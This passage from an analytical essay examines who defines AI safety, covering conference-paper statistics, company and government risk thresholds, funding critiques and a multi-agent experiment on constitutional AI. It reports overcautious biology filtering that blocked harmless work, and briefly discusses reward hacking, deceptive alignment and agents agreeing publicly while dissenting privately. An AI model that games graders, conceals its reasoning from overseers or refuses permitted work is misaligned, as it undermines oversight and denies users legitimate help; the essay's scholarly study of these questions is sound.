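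One objection to broadening the field is that it would then neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. But they stipulate that people in the broad field rank projects purely by how much harm they prevent. Real funders would still have to weigh a small chance of disaster against a certain but smaller injury, and a broader definition of safety doesn't settle how to do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also place questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because people don't naturally ask them in terms of harm, so the question of who should define safety would fall outside even their broad version of the field.

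Silva bases the complaint about narrowness on data from 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Working from titles and abstracts, language models classified 2,182 of the papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
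|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

To get these numbers, Silva used the narrow definition of safety found in company frameworks, arguing that it determines which risks trigger action. Papers on social bias in language models therefore counted as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva concedes that this makes the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction", and offers three checks meant to be independent of the label.

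The first check found only eight safety papers that mention race. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sorting rule had already placed most papers on racial bias outside the safety class. The second check covered vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety. This check is better because vocabulary was coded regardless of a paper's class. It picked up papers showing that toxicity filters and similar safety measures harm speakers of African American English, but these papers present the work as ethics. The third check covered where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers. A second language model largely agreed with the labels for race and for harm to people, although a single author judged the cases where the two models differed.

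The data support the claim that two research communities divide the subject between them, and that only one of them pays much attention to race. Silva's explanation draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, not Foucault. Wynter argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity as a whole. Silva concludes that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. Counting abstracts can't establish that, because an ordinary division of labour between specialists would produce much the same counts. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which counts against the view that catastrophe dominates the research. However, the study left out preprints and company reports, where some of that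 work appears.

The opposite complaint is that "safety" now covers too much. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the word's meaning widened but take no position on whether this is progress. In safety engineering, their starting point, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words like "bullying" and "trauma".

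Fearnley and Habli quote other people's objections to a wide meaning of safety. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti pointed out that the American agency for workplace safety deals with physical harm, and asked readers to imagine it also handling discrimination and layoffs. A body responsible for so many problems may handle none of them well, and a company can more easily pass off a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli also see benefits in the wider meaning, because it encourages developers to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

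These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different ideas of what "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the focus on catastrophe as a restriction, while Fearnley and Habli count extinction among the things that stretched the word. Those who find the definition too narrow disagree more sharply with each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams, but Silva warns against using the study as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". A wider definition brings more harms to the attention of people with money and influence, but it also gives those people more say over how to study those harms.

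### Companies and governments as definers

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In November it judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

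Unlike the pupils in the schools Foucault described, Anthropic thus set the threshold, tested its own model and decided whether it had passed, and it can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

Anthropic's judgements about danger also affect what other people can do. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology, while organizations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. These limits can change quickly. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made an earlier Fable model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping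 too much harmless work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A virologist and a botanist with equally innocent questions could therefore be treated differently under a rule that neither helped make.

There is a good case for letting developers define safety and harm. They have access to a model before anyone else, know how they trained it, and employ people who understand what it can do. OpenAI has argued that nobody can guide the technology well without working at its cutting edge. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A company can act faster than a government. It can rewrite a threshold in weeks, and could correct an overcautious filter well before a legislature scheduled a hearing.

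However, Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Outside evaluators help, but developers partly control the terms. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, used access and information provided by Anthropic to assess how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment did not cover biology.

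The argument from expertise also answers only part of the question. Anthropic's biologists may be the best judges of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but their expertise doesn't settle how much of that risk other people should bear, or in return for what. Fearnley and Habli point out that even ordinary engineering has no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that deciding what is acceptable involves value judgements. Technical knowledge gives a company no special standing to make those judgements for everyone else.

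Governments have a better claim to define safety and harm, but their definitions change too. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, its list of "safety-relevant properties" included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and a system's influence on democracy. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

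The American AI Safety Institute had described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its stated remit now also included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The term "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, replaced the broad reference to the risks of advanced AI.

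Staff of the British institute also belong to the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition dropped bias too. The writers had full discretion over the content and gave their own reasons for narrowing it, so this is not evidence that anyone told them to drop bias. In Foucault's account, power can operate without such an instruction. If a government, a panel of experts and several companies each have a defensible reason to leave discrimination to somebody else, it can be left off most of the lists that lead to action without anyone having decided to exclude it.

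## Power/knowledge turned on the AI safety field

Some critics think power and knowledge sustain each other within the AI safety field itself. They object to how the field decides what counts as knowledge, how its warnings may help the companies that build AI, and how developers train models to behave. All three objections resemble Foucault's arguments, but only the one about training is based on his work.

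### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In 2022, while the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety, a group of researchers then at Princeton began to study the people he was funding. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024), describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and from the study of risks to humanity's survival. The paper examines four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It uses the concept of "epistemic culture", from the sociology of science, to study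 how moral convictions and claims to knowledge become hard to separate.

The forum LessWrong shows how this can work. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand. Readers then vote on posts, and votes from users with higher standing count for more. Users the community already trusts therefore have the most say in who else gains its trust.

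Forecasts have authority in the field because nobody can observe a catastrophe in advance, so the estimate of someone with a good record is the nearest thing to data. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of proven forecasters found informative. The contest rewarded changes to the fund's probabilities for particular events, so it had little to offer anyone who thought the fund was asking the wrong questions. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, then went bankrupt, and Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

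Another large funder ran a successor, the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, which awarded $225,000 to six entries in 2023. One winner, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argued that models would probably not learn to fake good behaviour. Its prize suggests that the funder did not only want to hear its own fears repeated. The contests seem to have restricted how entrants could argue more than what they could conclude.

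Ahmed's complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that Future Fund money sometimes bought out the teaching time of computer science professors, who thought of it as just another grant. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Readers can't take an interest into account if they don't know about it, although undisclosed funding doesn't make a result wrong.

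Funding also affects which methods researchers learn. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that past grant programmes, including one from OpenAI and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly funded technical work. It argues that research on how people use AI, whatever its merits, struggles to become established when the leading institutions don't practise it.

Although Ahmed and her colleagues use a different theory, their account comes close to what Foucault called a regime of truth, since it covers both the community's accepted methods and the standing of the people who use them. But they deliberately left out other communities, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than economics or AI ethics, for example. It also doesn't establish which of the community's claims are accurate.

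### Catastrophe as a company strategy

A blunter criticism is that companies talk about catastrophe because it benefits them. In his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls such talk an "apparatus of power". He argues that by warning that AI could destroy humanity, executives present themselves as the only people who can prevent it and distract from matters like the surveillance of warehouse workers.

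Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to bad findings by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, do something new by exaggerating future dangers so that present ones look small. He points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

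The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but other events don't. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized that warning, and prominent scientists signed it too. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If the purpose of catastrophe talk was to keep regulators away, others were now using it to argue for regulation.

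The critics also disagree about causes. O'Sullivan thinks the companies are after profit, yet he traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence to mathematicians and nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, long before these companies existed. The philosopher Émile P. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half of the explanation. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a group of utopian ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, inspired the founding of companies such as DeepMind. If they are right, many founders believed their own warnings. The tobacco comparison then fits badly, because the founders of cigarette companies weren't motivated by a belief that their product would transform human history.

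In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and fixed their analysis in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

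This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee can't use the same hour for both. Kayser-Bril's complaint is mostly about politicians, and testing it would require comparing hearings, budgets and staff time before and after 2023.

A self-serving warning may still be true, so the case that warnings about AI are badly supported has to rest on the warnings themselves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for evidence of weak support in the academic literature. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 233 records and kept 81 papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a tendency to treat AI as a rival person. One paper predicted that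 AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few of the papers considered who owns the infrastructure or how companies and governments would behave.

The review is a fair criticism of those papers, but it is a poor guide to the AI safety field as a whole. Its search covered only articles in the two databases, which leaves out company reports and most preprints, where much of the experimental work appears. Bareis and colleagues also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. That may be true of human extinction, but some steps in the argument can be tested now.

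"Reward hacking" is when an AI system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects the concept to scenarios of deceptive machines by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post who did much to start the field. A genealogy of the idea would include philosophers, blog posts and effective altruist money. But a tester can give a system a task with a flawed grader and see whether it exploits the flaw.

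Whoever designs a test for cheating by AI models decides what counts as cheating, and a different definition would give a different count. No count would show that a cheating model will cause a disaster. But once the definition is fixed, the result doesn't depend on who first worried about the problem, so a concept with a partisan history can still describe something real.

The question "who benefits?" also fits poorly with the theory that critics might use to support it, because Foucault advised against looking for an owner of power. O'Sullivan says the shift of attention is "neither accidental nor benign", which implies that somebody intends it. Kayser-Bril is closer to Foucault, perhaps unintentionally. He doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks they noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. He adds that politicians and journalists probably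 found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) explains the same spread with a different concept, the "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around it. American limits on chip exports to China, for example, are largely about competition but can also count as a safety measure. Wang thinks this looseness lets commercial and political interests be pursued in the name of safety, and also lets opponents contest the word. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with a deepfake.

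### Training as pastoral power

Foucault used the term "pastoral power" for rule through care, which he traced to the Christian clergy. A pastor is responsible for the salvation of each member of the flock, and so has to know what goes on in their minds. He also needs more than the outward obedience a prison guard requires. Members examine their consciences, confess what they find, and learn to want what the pastor wants for them.

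Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, applies Foucault's ideas to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written list of principles and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers use its verdicts as the training signal. Fukui likens the self-criticism to confession. He argues that it produces a model that obeys as a matter of character, and so can't tell its makers' values from its own. "Iatrogenesis" means harm caused by medical treatment, and Fukui, a psychiatrist who works with sex offenders, thinks alignment causes harm of this kind. Some of his patients learn to explain perfectly why their crimes were wrong without becoming any less likely to reoffend.

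To test the idea, he put four AI agents in a simulated research institute for seven days. On each turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. The agents started with introductions, moved on to politics, sex and punishment, and ended with a vote on whether to expel somebody. In 121 runs, every agent was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some had no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), some had Meta's standard safety prompt, and some had that prompt plus six principles and an instruction to check each output against them. Half of the conditions also included a hidden filter that blocked one agent's remarks about sex.

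Fukui scored the agents on a "dissociation index", which rises when agents write more monologues, use more protective language and use fewer sexual words. He reads a high score as outward compliance combined with inner conflict.

| Instructions | Japanese, hidden filter | Japanese, no filter | English, hidden filter | English, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | −1.69 | −1.30 | −0.23 | −2.41 |
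| Safety prompt | −0.05 | +0.22 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Safety prompt, principles and self-checking | +1.72 | +1.23 | +1.64 | +1.35 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is large in every column. Fukui also read the monologues from an early batch of five filtered runs with the full instructions. In 67% of them, an agent that had just agreed with the group in public then expressed conflict in private. He found no cases of this among the filtered English-language agents without a system prompt.

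The effect is real, but Foucault isn't needed to explain it. An agent told to use principles and check itself will probably use more protective words and fewer sexual ones because the instructions ask for that. It can also easily check itself in a monologue. All three parts of the index could therefore rise because the model followed its prompt. An agent even gets a higher dissociation score for better behaviour, such as dropping sexual remarks and speaking up for others. Fukui concedes that he built the index after seeing the pattern it describes, that it counts keywords without regard to context, and that he has not ruled out other explanations.

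Fukui also changed only the prompt. Constitutional AI changes a model through training, and he did not compare a model trained that way with one that wasn't. He acknowledges this limit too, and it leaves the main claim about pastoral power untested.

With the full instructions, the hidden filter made no detectable difference to the index. The filter blocked only talk about sex, and these agents talked about sex less, so it had little to delete and would have little effect. Fukui instead concludes that the agents had become their own pastors, which would be closer to Foucault.

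Another 141 runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. To compare visible with hidden censorship, Fukui put one copy of each model in the same group. He used a second index, which rises with monologues and sexual words and falls with protective language. Hidden censorship gave the higher score in seven of eight combinations of model and language, which hints at a difference. When he compared hidden censorship with none at all, only one of the eight differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Japanese, GPT-4o and Grok-2 scored higher without censorship, but those runs used four copies of one model, so the two groups differed in more than censorship.

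Kristian D'Amato also reads chatbots through Foucault, but more cautiously, in *ChatGPT: towards AI subjectivity* (2024). He argues that current systems are not subjects in Foucault's sense, because they can't reflect on themselves or take part in forming themselves. If he is right, there is nobody for pastoral power to act on. Foucault said that power relations exist only where the other party has some freedom. Fukui treats the likeness as structural and accepts that the agents have no motives in the human sense. But pastoral power differs from other kinds in what it does to a person's inner life, so the concept loses most of its point when applied to something without one. It still matters who wrote the principles and who can change them, whether or not a chatbot has a conscience.

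### How powerful the field is

The critics also have institutions. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she had gathered papers that were hard to get published, and that the authors then reviewed one another's work. Jacob Metcalf called this "supportive" peer review, and said that earlier referees had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping. Those referees may have been protecting their field, or their criticism may have been fair. If a safety researcher described the same arrangement on LessWrong, Ahmed could cite it as evidence of insularity.

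The critics have funders too. Gebru's research institute, for example, opened in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. The two sides also meet. Ahmed opened a workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

A claim that the AI safety field is dominant also needs to specify where. Its members work in the leading companies and advise governments. Metcalf estimated that effective altruist and longtermist groups spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, though this spending doesn't by itself show influence. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that a Senate group's plan for AI made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on risks. In Silva's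 count of conference papers, safety papers were still a small minority in 2025.

In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force named the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. O'Sullivan could fairly say that the vocabulary of superintelligence has reached the top of government. But Trump used the word without the warning that AI safety researchers attach to it, which one would not expect if those researchers controlled the debate. The field looks strong inside a few companies and funding bodies and much weaker in Washington. Foucault studied power in particular institutions, so this unevenness would probably not have surprised him.

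Some people who work on AI safety accept that the field's standards of evidence are too low. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. He argues that to support a safety claim, a developer has to show that a model will not do something, even when people try to make it, and that a high average score can't establish this.

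Navaie checked ten alignment papers as a pilot. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such independent checks could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for research that companies may rely on when they release a model.

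The code would answer part of Ahmed's criticism, because a claim would have to survive scrutiny from people outside the group that made it. Navaie wants "affected communities" to be able to inspect and contest the evidence, and he proposes four levels of disclosure so that keeping dangerous details secret doesn't mean keeping everything secret. He recognizes that a laboratory that adopts the code alone may fall behind its rivals, so he looks to institutions to spread it. But the code only governs how researchers support safety claims they have already made, so a developer that never claims its model treats Black and white job applicants equally would have nothing to verify.
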